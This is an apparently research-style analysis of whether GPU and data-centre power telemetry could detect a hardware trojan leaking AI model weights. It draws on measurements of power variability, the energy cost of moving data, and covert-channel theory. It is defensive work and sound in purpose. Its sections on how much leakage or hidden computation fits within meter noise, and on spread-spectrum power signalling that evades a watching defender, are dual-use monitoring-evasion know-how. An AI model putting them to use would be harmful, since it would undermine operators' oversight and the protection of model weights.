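One way to smooth a GPU's power draw is to give it pointless arithmetic whenever the real work pauses. Meta did this in a 150-megawatt data center with about 83,000 GB200s, Nvidia accelerators that can draw up to 1,200 watts each. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filler program can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU. The program runs all the time but does less when its own instructions start to take longer, which indicates that the real job needs the arithmetic units. It slowed training by less than 3% and removed the training pulses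 from the cluster's power record. Because the GPU itself draws the extra power, readings become flatter at every level from the GPU to the building.

The GB200 also has built-in power smoothing, which limits how fast power can rise and fall and can hold it above a floor of up to 90% of TDP. Choukse and colleagues tested a 65% floor on real hardware with a simple test program. They only simulated the 90% floor on a real training job, where it increased energy use by 10.5%. Even at that setting, power can vary by at least 20% of TDP (240 watts on a 1,200-watt GPU), because the chip allows brief peaks of 110%.

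A third option is a battery or similar storage in the rack, which charges during quiet phases and supplies power during busy ones. Choukse and colleagues also simulated this. The GPU's power readings would swing as much as before, but readings from meters between the rack and the grid would be flatter, so a mismatch between GPU and building readings wouldn't by itself be suspicious.

Smoothing could hide a trojan's power draw. If the chip tops up its power to reach a fixed floor and a trojan draws an extra watt, the chip needs one watt less of filler, and the total stays the same. None of these teams tested this, but it is a reason not to assume that a small change would stand out in a smoothed GPU's flat power readings.

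Operators may also switch power smoothing on and off. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* says the smoothing feature built into newer Nvidia racks lasts one to two years, depending on use, and Oracle uses software instead. A baseline recorded with smoothing on would not suit the same GPU with smoothing off.

Power limits cause similar shifts. Meta's controller lowers the limits of many GPUs when the equipment that supplies their power nears its capacity. In one test, a surge lasted one minute, but the lower limits stayed in place for another six minutes, and the average power of the affected servers fell by about 7%. The controller's log easily explains this drop, which would otherwise look like an anomaly.

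### Inference follows its users

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy. In decode, it generates the answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and the arithmetic units spend much of each step waiting for data from memory. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) puts prefill at 80–90% of TDP and decode at 40–60%. For an H100, that would be 560–630 watts in prefill and 280–420 watts in decode.

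The power gap between prefill and decode can be smaller. When *AIMeter* (2025) separated the two phases with a 15-second pause on one A800, a version of the A100, prefill's peak power was nearly 90 watts higher than decode's, and its power also fluctuated more.

Serving software normally mixes these phases. It adds new requests to the batch as they arrive, so a GPU may process one user's prompt while generating answers for others, and its power depends on the mix. In *From Servers to Sites*, measured GPU power closely followed the number of active requests until the GPU reached its limit.

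Vercellino and colleagues found that the power of a server with four H100s, running the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, levelled off near 2.8 kilowatts at a modest 25 prompts a second. Power changed more between 10 and 20 prompts a second than between 100 and 1,000, so a busy server should have steadier average power than a lightly loaded one. However, power sometimes dropped suddenly even when the team kept the request rate constant.

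Over longer periods, readings vary with when people use the service. The same team simulated a one-megawatt inference center using request patterns from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its load rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower at weekends. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference doesn't cause the repeated building-wide fluctuations that training does. Users don't all send requests at the same time, so fast changes on different servers partly cancel, but the daily cycle remains.

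### Identical GPUs that behave differently

GPUs of the same model differ in power draw and speed, even on the same work. *ClusterBench* (2026) explains that small manufacturing differences affect how fast each chip can run and how much current it leaks. The GPU's power management then adjusts its clock frequency to stay within power and temperature limits. One chip may need more power than another to run at the same speed, or may run more slowly at the same power.

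*Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022), an early study by Sinha and colleagues, compared five clusters that differed in size, cooling and GPU maker. According to a summary in *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025), performance varied most on arithmetic-heavy programs, and each GPU's performance relative to the others stayed consistent over time.

Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues from Meta and Harvard have since measured a much larger fleet. For *PRISM* (2025), they ran matrix multiplications, the main operation in neural networks, on more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs from several generations. Running times varied between GPUs by 1.6% to 14%, depending on the test and the hardware. Among the A100s, clock frequencies differed by about 500 megahertz, which corresponded to a 140-watt difference in power. A single alarm threshold in watts for all A100s would have to allow for that difference,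 so it would miss any leak that adds only a few watts.

The team also collected average clock frequencies from 286,212 H100s that were fully in use. The averages ranged from about 945 to 1,980 megahertz. The GPUs were not all running the same test, so this range includes differences between jobs as well as between chips.

Differences between individual chips are only partly constant, so a defender could not fully correct for them with a single measurement. *GEM* (2026), a study of inference on three kinds of accelerator, found that the same GPUs in a server remained the slowest and the fastest at every batch size, but the gap between them widened as the load grew. A correction measured under light load would therefore be too small under heavy load.

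Individual GPUs also vary over time. Golden and colleagues repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times on one typical GPU per test and found variation of 1% to 6.5%. When the clock frequency changed, a software temperature limit was the cause 76% of the time. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports variation below 5% within single H100s and H200s, and notable differences between them. Earlier studies found very little variation within one GPU, but *PACER* (2026) argues that language models differ because they run many short programs with changing demands, and the power management keeps adjusting to them.

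Cooling accounts for some of these differences. *Lit Silicon* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) compared four GPUs in a server where eight AMD MI300X GPUs were training the same model. The hottest had a median temperature 15.5% above the coolest, and the fastest had a median clock frequency 6.2% above the slowest. Hotter GPUs were generally slower, but the slowest was only the second hottest, so temperature alone doesn't determine speed.

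A GPU's temperature depends partly on its position, because air warms up as it passes through a server. Go and colleagues found that GPUs at the rear ran hotter and slowed down more. The two chips in AMD's MI250 package differed by 5–10°C. A temperature alarm therefore needs a baseline for each position, and moving a GPU to another slot makes its old baseline less useful.

The type of cooling also changes what a server's power meter includes. *Cooling Matters* (2025) compared H100 servers on the same workloads and found that air-cooled servers drew 6.2 kilowatts on average, while liquid-cooled ones drew 5.2. An air-cooled server powers its own fans, which speed up when it gets hot, so a warm afternoon can raise the server's reading even if the GPUs' work hasn't changed.

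### Regular traffic in training, irregular traffic in serving

Training traffic alternates between bursts of data transfer and pauses for computation. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) measured this pattern during one training step of a 145-billion-weight model and found it to be regular. The layout of the model and the way engineers had divided it among the GPUs were enough to predict which GPUs would exchange data and how much.

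The amount follows from simple arithmetic. In a ring all-reduce, a common method in which each GPU passes data to its neighbor, N GPUs that each hold G bytes of gradients must each send

2G(N − 1) / N

bytes per step. With 20 gigabytes of gradients and 256 GPUs, that is about 39.8 gigabytes per GPU, plus packet headers, whether the step takes 17 seconds or 21. Models that send each token to only a few specialised parts, called experts, are less regular, because the data affects which GPUs receive the most traffic.

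Training traffic can come in brief bursts. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a small test network training ResNet-50, traffic peaked at more than 60 times the average rate over intervals as long as 5 ms. A link can therefore be busy for a moment and still look almost unused in a one-minute average. Larger jobs may use their links much more.

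Large networks also produce repetitive traffic. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) analyzed a record of a real job on 256 A100s. It counted 65,870 cases of transfers competing for the same links at the same time, but only 1,488 distinct patterns among them.

Meta's GB200 cluster gives each GPU 800 gigabits per second of capacity for traffic to other GPUs and a separate 200 gigabits per second for everything else. The timing of traffic varies more than its volume. When Golden and colleagues timed all-reduce operations on Meta's H200 servers, large exchanges within a server took almost the same time on every run, but some exchanges between servers took up to ten times the average. In a training job on more than 64,000 GPUs, the median step took 19.3 seconds, and 90% of steps took between 17.6 and 21.6 seconds.

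Inference traffic depends on when people send requests and how long the answers are. Vercellino and colleagues describe two public sets of request records from Azure. One holds more than 44 million requests over nine days, or about 57 a second on average. The other covers 213 days of a regional service and shows bursts in the number of simultaneous conversations. A defender could not use the average from either set to predict traffic in a particular minute.

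The text a model returns uses little bandwidth. A thousand tokens is about 750 English words, or 4.5 kilobytes, so a server that returns 25 such answers a second sends roughly 110 kilobytes a second, not counting formatting and packet headers. Traffic inside the data center can be much heavier, because GPUs that share a model have to exchange intermediate results at every step.

### What remains after prediction

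If a defender can predict a reading from the job, they can subtract the prediction from the measured value to get the residual. A leak then has to stand out from the ordinary variation in the residual rather than from the full variation in the reading.

Suppose an H100 draws 700 watts for four seconds of each five-second step and 100 watts for the remaining second. Its power draw averages 580 watts, with a standard deviation of 240 watts. Subtracting a perfect prediction of this pattern would leave only sensor noise and unplanned variation. But if the prediction places both power changes 50 ms too early, it is wrong by 600 watts for 100 ms of every step. That error alone leaves a residual of about 85 watts, measured as a root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight.

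Accurate timing therefore matters as much as an accurate estimate of power. Because the steps in Meta's large job varied by several seconds, a defender would need the start and end times of each phase from the job's logs. Averaging over whole steps avoids most of the timing problem but loses any pattern within a step.

Inference is also partly predictable. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that total energy rises in proportion to output length, and prefill time in proportion to the number of new tokens in the prompt. *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) built a power model to estimate carbon emissions and tested it on inference steps not used to fit it. The model's average error in energy per step was at most 5.6%, equivalent to about 22 watts on a GPU drawing 400 watts.

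Averaging many steps shrinks random errors, so a one-watt leak might still be detectable despite an error of 22 watts per step. Averaging doesn't shrink slow drift caused by changes in a GPU's temperature or the mix of requests, and the 5.6% figure doesn't show how much of the error is drift.

Some models predict only the range of normal behavior. PRISM estimates the step time that 95% of steps stay below, and its estimates were within 5.4% of the measured values for 14 training jobs. It doesn't predict which steps will be slow, so a defender could use it to set a threshold but not to subtract the variation from each step.

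Like any baseline, a prediction fitted while a trojan is already leaking steadily will include the leak. Job logs also don't record everything that affects power. For example, power depends partly on the values a GPU multiplies, so two steps with identical schedules can use slightly different amounts of energy.

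## Could a power meter notice the energy that leaking costs?

Moving data takes energy, so a trojan that sends out a copy of the weights must draw some extra power, on top of the much larger swings that the workload causes. Unless the trojan varies its power on purpose to send a signal, the extra draw should stay roughly constant while the leak lasts:

ΔP = R × e

Here ΔP is the extra power in watts, R is the leak rate in bits per second, and e is the energy needed to move one bit.

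### What it costs to move a bit

Moving one bit takes so little energy that engineers measure it in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. Stolen weights would normally start in the GPU's high bandwidth memory (HBM), a set of stacked memory chips beside the processor. They would then cross the GPU, a link such as PCIe, and probably at least one network switch.

*TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) models the energy use of A100s by estimating the energy of each memory access and link transfer separately, mostly from published measurements. Its memory figure includes the energy used to move data across the GPU. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for an inference chip, gives a lower figure for a newer memory, HBM3e, but that figure covers only the memory itself.

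PCIe's energy use per bit has to be inferred from a comparison with NVLink-C2C, a short link between chips in one module. Evans's *NVIDIA Grace* puts NVLink-C2C at 1.3 pJ per bit and calls it more than five times as power-efficient as PCIe, which implies more than 6.5 pJ per bit for PCIe. NVIDIA's *NVLink-C2C* puts the advantage over the newer PCIe Gen 6 at up to six times, which implies at most 7.8 pJ per bit for Gen 6.

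El-Zahr and Zilberman, in *From Measurement to Emissions*, measured the power use of three switches, each with 32 ports of 100 gigabits per second, while varying the traffic. Each extra terabit per second added 5.2 to 16.6 watts, or 5.2 to 16.6 pJ per bit, and each packet added a little more. The switches used 72–83% of their maximum power when idle. A leak doesn't add to this idle power, so dividing a switch's total power by its traffic would greatly overstate the energy a leak uses.

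| Step | Energy per bit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an A100's memory, including the path across the GPU | 13.1 pJ | Karfakis and colleagues |
| HBM3e memory alone | 3.44 pJ | *RPU* |
| Link between GPUs | 8 pJ | Karfakis and colleagues |
| PCIe | About 6.5 to 7.8 pJ, inferred | Evans; NVIDIA |
| One switch, with 1,500-byte packets | 5.5 to 20 pJ | El-Zahr and Zilberman |

Dividing memory power by bandwidth gives a rough check on the memory figures. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* reports that memory drew at most 120 watts on the H100 and, apart from outliers, 220 watts on the H200. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) lists their memory bandwidths as 3.35 and 4.8 terabytes per second. If the memory was running at full speed, this gives 4.5 pJ per bit for the H100 and 5.7 for the H200, close to the other figures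 for memory alone.

Reading memory, crossing PCIe and passing through one switch therefore uses about 25 to 41 pJ per bit. The GPU's own sensor measures only the first two steps, which use about 20 pJ. A round figure of 50 pJ favors the defender and leaves room for the network card and the trojan's own circuits. A trojan that did a lot of processing on each bit could use more.

At 50 pJ per bit, a leak of 1 gigabit per second uses 0.05 watts and one of 100 gigabits per second uses 5 watts. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, so these leaks use 0.007% and 0.7% of that.

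The total energy is also small. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, and moving it once takes 56 joules at any speed. An H100 at full power uses that much in 0.08 seconds.

The leak probably wouldn't slow the job much either, because leaking 100 gigabits per second would use only 0.4% of an H100's memory bandwidth. Power readings can contain information that running times don't. Karfakis and colleagues found that A100 runs whose durations were within 10% of each other differed in energy use by a factor of up to 6.6, because memory traffic can happen at the same time as arithmetic without delaying it.

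### How long a meter has to average

The defender has to find ΔP in the residual, after subtracting the job's predicted draw. If the residual scatters by σ watts, a constant extra draw stands out in the average of N independent readings by

d = ΔP√N / σ

standard deviations. To reach a chosen d, the defender needs N = (dσ/ΔP)² readings.

Suppose σ is 30 watts, the meter gives one reading a second and the defender wants d = 5. If the alarm threshold is 4.5 standard deviations, as in the earlier example with 10,000 GPUs, a shift of 5 standard deviations would trigger the alarm about 69% of the time.

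| Leak rate | Extra power | Time to reach d = 5 | Data sent by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 0.05 W | 104 days | 1.1 petabytes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 0.5 W | 25 hours | 112 terabytes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 5 W | 15 minutes | 11 terabytes |

The 50 pJ, the 30 watts, the reading rate and the threshold are all illustrative. Thirty watts is a plausible prediction error because it is about 4% of an H100's maximum power, and the model by Karfakis and colleagues missed measured A100 energy by 3.0% to 6.8% on average. But a model may be wrong by the same amount every time it predicts a particular job, in which case the error isn't random.

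The required time grows with the square of σ, so a leak can be detected much sooner on a GPU whose power readings vary less. With the 0.1-watt σ of the idle H100s described earlier, detecting a 0.05-watt leak would take 100 readings instead of nine million. Correlation between readings increases the required time. If ten successive readings contain only as much information as one independent reading, every time in the table becomes ten times longer.

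The last column of the table matters more than the waiting times. At 100 gigabits per second, a leak copies the 140-gigabyte model in 11 seconds, when d has reached only about 0.6. At 1 gigabit per second, the copy takes 19 minutes and d reaches 0.06. By the time d reaches 5, the faster leak could have sent the model 80 times and the slower one about 8,000 times.

For a fixed amount of data, B bits, the leak lasts B/R seconds. With one reading a second, the formula becomes

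d = e√(BR) / σ

Leaking more slowly therefore makes a single theft harder to detect, even though the defender has longer to collect readings. Averaging those readings helps mainly against a trojan that keeps leaking, whether it sends new data, such as users' prompts, or resends the model after reaching the end, as Barbaza and colleagues' Wi-Fi trojan did.

### A floor that waiting cannot lower

Averaging doesn't remove the error of a miscalibrated sensor, because the averaging formula applies only to errors that are as likely to be high as low and that change from one reading to the next. Yang and colleagues ran a test program repeatedly on an RTX 3090 and compared the energy reported by nvidia-smi with the reading from an external meter. As they added repetitions, the spread of the results shrank to about 0.5%, but their average settled about 5% below the true value.

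Comparing a GPU's power readings with earlier ones from the same GPU cancels a constant calibration error but not drift, which changes the power the GPU draws from week to week even when it isn't leaking data.

Memory is one source of drift. In *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) repeated the same operation for 30 minutes at a time on 36 HBM2 chips, an older generation of memory than the H100's. All the chips drew more current as they warmed up. One representative chip drew 3.9% more current for the same reads at its highest temperature than at its lowest.

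The same team measured memory power of up to 248 watts on H200 GPUs. If that memory responded to heat similarly, the same warming would add nearly 10 watts, as much as a leak of about 190 gigabits per second would. This estimate extrapolates across two generations of memory, so it gives only a rough sense of scale.

A defender can correct for some of this, because current rose almost linearly with temperature and GPUs report their memory temperature. But the chips took about 20 minutes to reach a stable temperature, longer than the 15 minutes of averaging in the example. The boards had no fans, so a well-cooled GPU might settle sooner.

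Data values are harder to correct for. Olgun and colleagues found that memory used 29.4% more power when the signals on one set of internal wires changed constantly than when they stayed the same. These were artificial extremes, but they show that memory power can change even when the number of bytes doesn't. A training job's average power could shift slightly for days after it moves on to different data.

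If drift leaves an uncertainty of δ watts, the formula becomes

d = ΔP / √(σ²/N + δ²)

As N grows, the first term under the root shrinks toward zero and d approaches ΔP/δ. With δ = 1 watt, again an illustrative figure, that limit is 0.05 for the 0.05-watt leak and 5 for the 5-watt leak. Waiting ten years instead of 104 days would not raise d above 0.05 for the smaller leak.

A leak would also be hard to detect from the power draw of a network switch. El-Zahr and Zilberman measured their switches' power with rack power units accurate to within 1 watt. A leak of 100 gigabits per second would add only about 0.5 to 2 watts to the draw of one of those switches.

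### How much computation a power trace can hide

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) study a related problem in arms-control-style agreements on AI. An operator declares how much computation a machine has done, and an outside verifier checks the declaration with a trusted meter on the power supply. They asked how much undeclared computation the operator could add before the meter readings proved that something was wrong.

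Their analysis starts from an energy balance:

total energy = declared work + hidden work + overhead

The verifier measures only the machine's total power draw, and has to accept any total that honest work could explain. If the declared work could plausibly have used more energy than it did, a cheating operator can use the difference for hidden work. The operator can also pass off hidden work as overhead, the power the machine draws for anything other than computing, because the verifier doesn't know exactly how much of the total is overhead.

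Let h be the fraction of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up. Its energy per operation lies between r_low and r_high, the overhead is uncertain by ΔP₀ watts, the machine can do F declared-type operations per second, and the cheapest hidden operation costs c joules. As a fraction of the machine's declared capacity, the energy balance allows hidden work of at most

[h(r_high − r_low) + ΔP₀/F] / c

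The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. This capacity limit is

(1 − h)γ

where γ is how much faster the hidden operations run than the declared ones. The smaller of the two limits applies. A busier machine provides more energy to hide behind but less free time, so the worst case lies in between.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on A100s by running fixed-size matrix multiplications in 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use. Changing only the values changed the energy per operation by a factor of 1.88, because multiplying zeros switches far fewer transistors than multiplying varied numbers. In the 16-bit format assumed for the declared work, each operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ.

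Idle draw ranged from 62.9 watts, on a cold GPU that had not yet started a program, to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. It then fell from 96.2 to 76.5 watts over five successive measurements. This undermines the optimistic calculation for idle GPUs above, because an idle GPU's draw can be very steady from one second to the next and still have several idle levels. Allowing 5% for meter error, the researchers put the uncertainty in overhead at 41.2 watts.

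To estimate how much energy the hidden work uses, they added increasing amounts of it to a fixed ten-second program and measured how much the total energy rose per added operation. The least energy-intensive kind, 8-bit multiplication of zeros, used at least 0.51 pJ per operation.

With these figures, the worst case is 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity when the declared work uses 42% of that capacity. This can exceed 1 because an A100's rated speed for 8-bit operations is twice that for 16-bit ones.

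The researchers also tested how much of this room a cheater could use. They compared an honest run on data that made the arithmetic use more energy with a cheating run that did the same declared work on data that needed less, and added hidden work. The hidden work used 0.41 of the machine's capacity, while the cheating run's total energy stayed within the honest run's normal scatter. The true maximum is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

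The upper figure falls to 0.34 if the verifier knows the clock speed of the original run and can repeat the declared work on trusted hardware to measure its energy use. Without the clock speed, the figure stays near 1, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method for determining the clock speed is ready to deploy. If the hidden work must also use as much energy per operation as two pieces of a real language model they measured, the figure falls to 0.071. Ruling out the cold-GPU idle level as well lowers it to 0.059.

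The paper lists several limitations, which don't all affect the result in the same direction. The platform didn't allow control of the clock, so a cheater who can control it might hide more than the measurements suggest. The energy readings also came from the GPU's own counter, and Nvidia doesn't specify how accurate that counter is on the A100. An external meter would add its own calibration error and include power conversion and cooling, which would make leaking easier to hide.

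The upper limits, however, assume that every quantity takes the value that most favors the cheater at the same time, which may be impossible. The hidden operations that use the least energy multiply zeros, so they compute nothing useful. The 0.34 and everything below it depend on an assumed difference of 0.05 pJ per operation between the verifier's hardware and the operator's. All the measurements come from one GPU model in one cluster, and the formula doesn't extend to a building full of GPUs.

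### From hidden arithmetic to stolen data

Kimpson and colleagues did not study trojans, so applying their results to trojans is an inference. The main difference is that a trojan that only moves data needs far less energy than hidden computation. In the cheating run that hid 41% of the A100's capacity, the hidden work added roughly 69 watts. At 50 pJ per bit, the same power would move about 1.4 terabits per second, which is more than the 0.8 terabits per second that each GPU in Meta's GB200 cluster has for traffic to other GPUs.

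Their worst cases can also be converted back into watts by multiplying the number of hidden operations per second by the energy each one uses. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their figures and are not results they report.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden work, as a multiple of declared capacity | Unexplained power | Leak that would fit, at 50 pJ per bit |
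|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 | 184 W | 3.7 terabits per second |
| Also the cost of the declared work, from repeating it | 0.34 | 54 W | 1.1 terabits per second |
| Also that hidden work costs as much as the language model pieces | 0.071 | 56 W | 1.1 terabits per second |
| Also that the GPU was never cold | 0.059 | 46 W | 0.9 terabits per second |
| Also the overhead, reported directly by a trusted sensor | 0.030 | 24 W | 0.5 terabits per second |

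The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from assuming that each hidden operation uses more energy, not from any reduction in the unexplained power. That assumption is irrelevant to a trojan that does almost no arithmetic. Even in the strictest row, the unexplained power could cover a leak that sends the 140-gigabyte model in under three seconds.

These worst cases assume an operator who is trying to deceive the verifier, but in the trojan case the operator is the defender. An honest operator knows which job ran and can log its clock speed, repeat it on the same data and choose when to measure. Data that takes unusually little power to process could help hide a leak, but nothing guarantees that the job will have such data when the trojan is leaking. So a defender could do much better than the table suggests.

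Eight repetitions of one honest run averaged 1,291 joules per ten-second window, with a scatter of 4.4 joules, or 0.44 watts. A leak that drew 5 watts would stand out from that scatter in a single window. A 0.05-watt leak would reach d = 5 after about five and a half hours, but only if nothing drifted by even a hundredth of a watt in that time.

The defender would also need a clean run for comparison, and a GPU that has leaked from the start can't provide one. Comparing it with another GPU would bring back the differences between chips. Kimpson and colleagues found that their energy figures agreed to within 2–3% on three more A100s of the same model. On a GPU drawing 400 watts, a 2–3% difference is 8 to 12 watts, which is the power needed to leak 160 to 240 gigabits per second.

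A GPU running at its power limit can't draw an extra 5 watts for the leak, so it would probably lower its clock slightly and the power reading would stay the same. The leak would then slow the job by less than 1%, which would be hard to notice in jobs whose step times can vary by 10% or more for ordinary reasons.

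## Would data signalled through power or heat stand out from the workload?

A trojan could also send data by varying the GPU's power draw. Its designer can choose the size of the variation, but making it large enough for a distant receiver, perhaps on the building's supply, to detect amid the noise of thousands of other devices also makes it easier for the defender to detect. The defender's sensor is on the GPU's own circuit board, where the variation is clearest.

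### Why a receiver can read what a defender misses

*Trojan Side-Channels* (Lin, Kasper and colleagues, 2009) applied a radio technique called spread spectrum to trojans that leak encryption keys. The transmitter spreads each bit over a long sequence of small rises and falls that looks random to anyone who doesn't know it. A receiver that has the sequence can add up thousands of contributions that are each too weak to read alone. The paper's abstract describes signals below the device's effective noise level.

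Suppose a GPU's power varies around its predicted value with a standard deviation of 30 watts, and a trojan moves it 1 watt up or down at each reading, following a sequence the receiver knows. The receiver reverses the sign of every reading where the sequence goes down, then averages them all. This gives the signal the same sign in every reading, while the noise still cancels. After 22,500 readings, the noise in the average has shrunk to 0.2 watts, so the 1-watt signal is five standard deviations from zero and the receiver can read one bit. At ten readings a second, that takes about 38 minutes.

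A defender who doesn't know the sequence can't do this. The rises and falls cancel, so the GPU's average power doesn't change, and the averaging method from the previous section finds nothing. Only the spread of the readings grows, from 30 watts to 30.02. If the signal swings by A watts either side of the mean and the noise scatters by σ watts, the increase in spread stands out in N independent readings by

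d = A²√N / (√2 σ²)

standard deviations. Reaching d = 5 takes about 40 million readings, or 47 days at ten a second. By then the receiver has collected 1,800 bits, or 225 bytes. Efficient error correction could raise that to about 4 kilobytes.

Lin and colleagues write that "more leakage makes detection easier for everyone". Because A is squared in the formula and N is under a root, the number of readings the defender needs falls with the fourth power of the signal's size. A signal of 5 watts instead of 1 would reach d = 5 in under two hours.

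A receiver farther from the GPU loses much of its advantage. If 10,000 GPUs share a supply and the power of each varies independently with a standard deviation of 30 watts, their total power has a standard deviation of 3,000 watts. A single GPU would then have to swing its power by about 79 watts to send one bit an hour to a receiver on that supply, at the same confidence and sampling rate. The GPU's own sensor would show a swing of that size within seconds. During training the receiver would do even worse, because the GPUs' power rises and falls together. Several infected GPUs signalling in step could each use a smaller swing, but the defender can add up their readings too.

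### What hardware tests show about weak signals

Becker (2014), in *Intentional and Unintentional Side-Channels in Embedded Systems*, tested a harmless version of the same technique. A company that licenses chip designs can hide a spread-spectrum signal in a design's power draw, as a watermark to help it recognise stolen copies. Becker put such a watermark into an encryption circuit on a reprogrammable chip and measured the chip's power draw 250 million times a second. When the circuit was idle, about 100 clock cycles were enough to find the watermark. When it was busy, the watermark was also clear in a recording of 250,000 cycles.

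Ordinary activity on the chip slowed the receiver down but didn't stop it. Becker also tried to cancel the watermark by adding a second circuit that sent its exact opposite. The two circuits were wired differently, so the cancellation was imperfect, and the watermark still appeared in a recording of 10,000 cycles. A defender who tries to mask a spread-spectrum signal can therefore expect to reduce its data rate but not to stop it.

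GPU telemetry can also miss these signals because they are too fast. Lin and colleagues ran their test chip at 24 megahertz, so their 250,000-cycle recording lasted about 10 milliseconds, a tenth of the time between two power readings on an H100. The GPU's telemetry would capture a signal that short as only part of one reading, or miss it altogether. However, voltage regulators and capacitors smooth out fast variation before it reaches the mains, so a receiver would probably have to be in or very near the server.

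Trojans of this kind also work in manufactured chips. *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (2021) describes a 65-nanometer test chip with four encryption circuits, each containing a power-leaking trojan. In simulation, the trojans' signalling circuits drew between 13 and 249 microwatts, depending on the circuit and the data. Even the highest figure is 400 times smaller than the 0.1-watt scatter in an idle H100's power, and is below one milliwatt, the unit in which NVML reports power. The researchers could switch off the other encryption circuits while measuring one, which an attacker monitoring a busy data center can't do.

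To find a spread-spectrum trojan, Lin and colleagues suggest averaging many power recordings made with one key, changing a single bit of the key, averaging a new set of recordings, and subtracting one average from the other. The difference shows any power draw that depends on that bit, including the trojan's signal. They left experiments on detectability for later work.

The same idea could apply to model weights, but arithmetic on different weights uses different amounts of power even on a clean GPU. The tester would therefore have to change weights that are stored in memory while the GPU computes something else. This test would miss a trojan that leaks only the weights in use.

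### The square-root law

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) shows that a sender can hide only about √n bits from a watching defender over n uses of a noisy channel. AWGN stands for additive white Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve and is independent from one moment to the next. Under this limit, now known as the square-root law, a sender who uses the channel 100 times as often can hide only ten times as many bits.

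The signal counts as hidden if the defender's best test can't bring α + β below 1 − ε, where α is the chance of a false alarm, β is the chance of a missed detection, and ε is as small as the sender likes. A defender who ignores the readings and guesses has α + β = 1. If the sender transmits substantially more than √n bits, then as n grows, either the defender detects the signal almost surely or the receiver can't decode the message reliably.

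The formula for d above implies that the sender has to shrink A² in proportion to 1/√N to keep d constant as N grows. When the signal is weak, the number of bits each use can carry is proportional to A², so the total over N uses is proportional to N × 1/√N, or √N.

The law rests on several assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian, independent and of constant strength, both for the receiver and for the defender.
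- The sender and receiver share a secret, such as the sequence, that is long enough for the whole message.
- The sender knows a minimum level for the defender's noise. Without it, the sender can hide even less.
- The defender observes every use of the channel.

The defender does not need to know the sender's code. Bash and colleagues proved the upper limit for a defender who only squares the readings, averages them and compares the result with a threshold.

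Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, extended the law to a defender who first subtracts everything predictable. That is close to the position of an operator who knows which job a GPU is running. For a large number of uses, the most that a sender can hide is approximately

B = (σ₀² / (σ_B² ln 2)) × √(δn)

bits. Here σ₀ is the scatter of the defender's residual, which includes both sensor noise and prediction error, and σ_B is the scatter of the receiver's readings. The number δ sets how much statistical evidence the sender is willing to leave. At δ = 0.02, the defender's two error rates add up to at least 0.9.

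If the defender's and receiver's readings are equally noisy and the trojan signals ten times a second, it can hide about 190 bits in a day and 3,600 bits, or 450 bytes, in a year. The 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 gigabytes. If the receiver's readings have 100 times the scatter of the defender's, as in the shared supply example, the trojan can hide less than one bit a year.

The formula also gives the defender a reason to predict power accurately, because the amount a sender can hide grows with the square of σ₀, the scatter of the residual. Halving σ₀ cuts that amount to a quarter. Ahmadi and colleagues found that when the scatter changes over time in a known way, the total a sender can hide grows with the square root of the sum of σ⁴ over all uses, so the noisiest moments contribute most.

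For example, suppose a job's residual scatters by 10 watts in 90% of readings and by 100 watts in the other 10%, when the GPU switches between computing and communicating. If better timing from the job's logs reduced the larger scatter to 10 watts as well, the total a trojan could hide would fall by a factor of about 32.

### Do GPU workloads meet the law's assumptions?

A GPU's residual is unlikely to follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), because mistimed phases cause brief, very large errors between long stretches of small ones. Slow drift also means successive readings aren't independent. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude non-Gaussian residuals from their results, so the figures above indicate scale but aren't guarantees.

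The square-root law assumes that the defender observes every use of the channel, and this assumption fails for fast signals. A trojan that changes the power thousands of times a second uses the channel thousands of times between readings. The law would still limit what the trojan could hide from a fast off-chip probe, but it is of little use for estimating what the trojan could hide from ordinary telemetry.

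For slow signals, the most important assumption is that the noise is constant and known. If the defender knows the residual's scatter only to within 1%, 30.3 watts is as plausible as 30. A signal of about 4 watts either side of the mean raises the scatter by that much, so the defender can't tell it from an ordinary change in the workload, however many readings accumulate. At ten signals a second, a receiver with 30 watts of noise could get at most about 1.5 kilobytes a day.

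Theorists have found the same effect. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) cites earlier work in which the square-root law fails when a defender is uncertain about its noise power. The number of hidden bits per use then approaches a positive constant instead of zero. According to *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015), this happens even if the noise power stays within known bounds, because the defender has no constant baseline for comparison. It also notes that a defender who doesn't know when a message may come has to watch for much longer than the message lasts.

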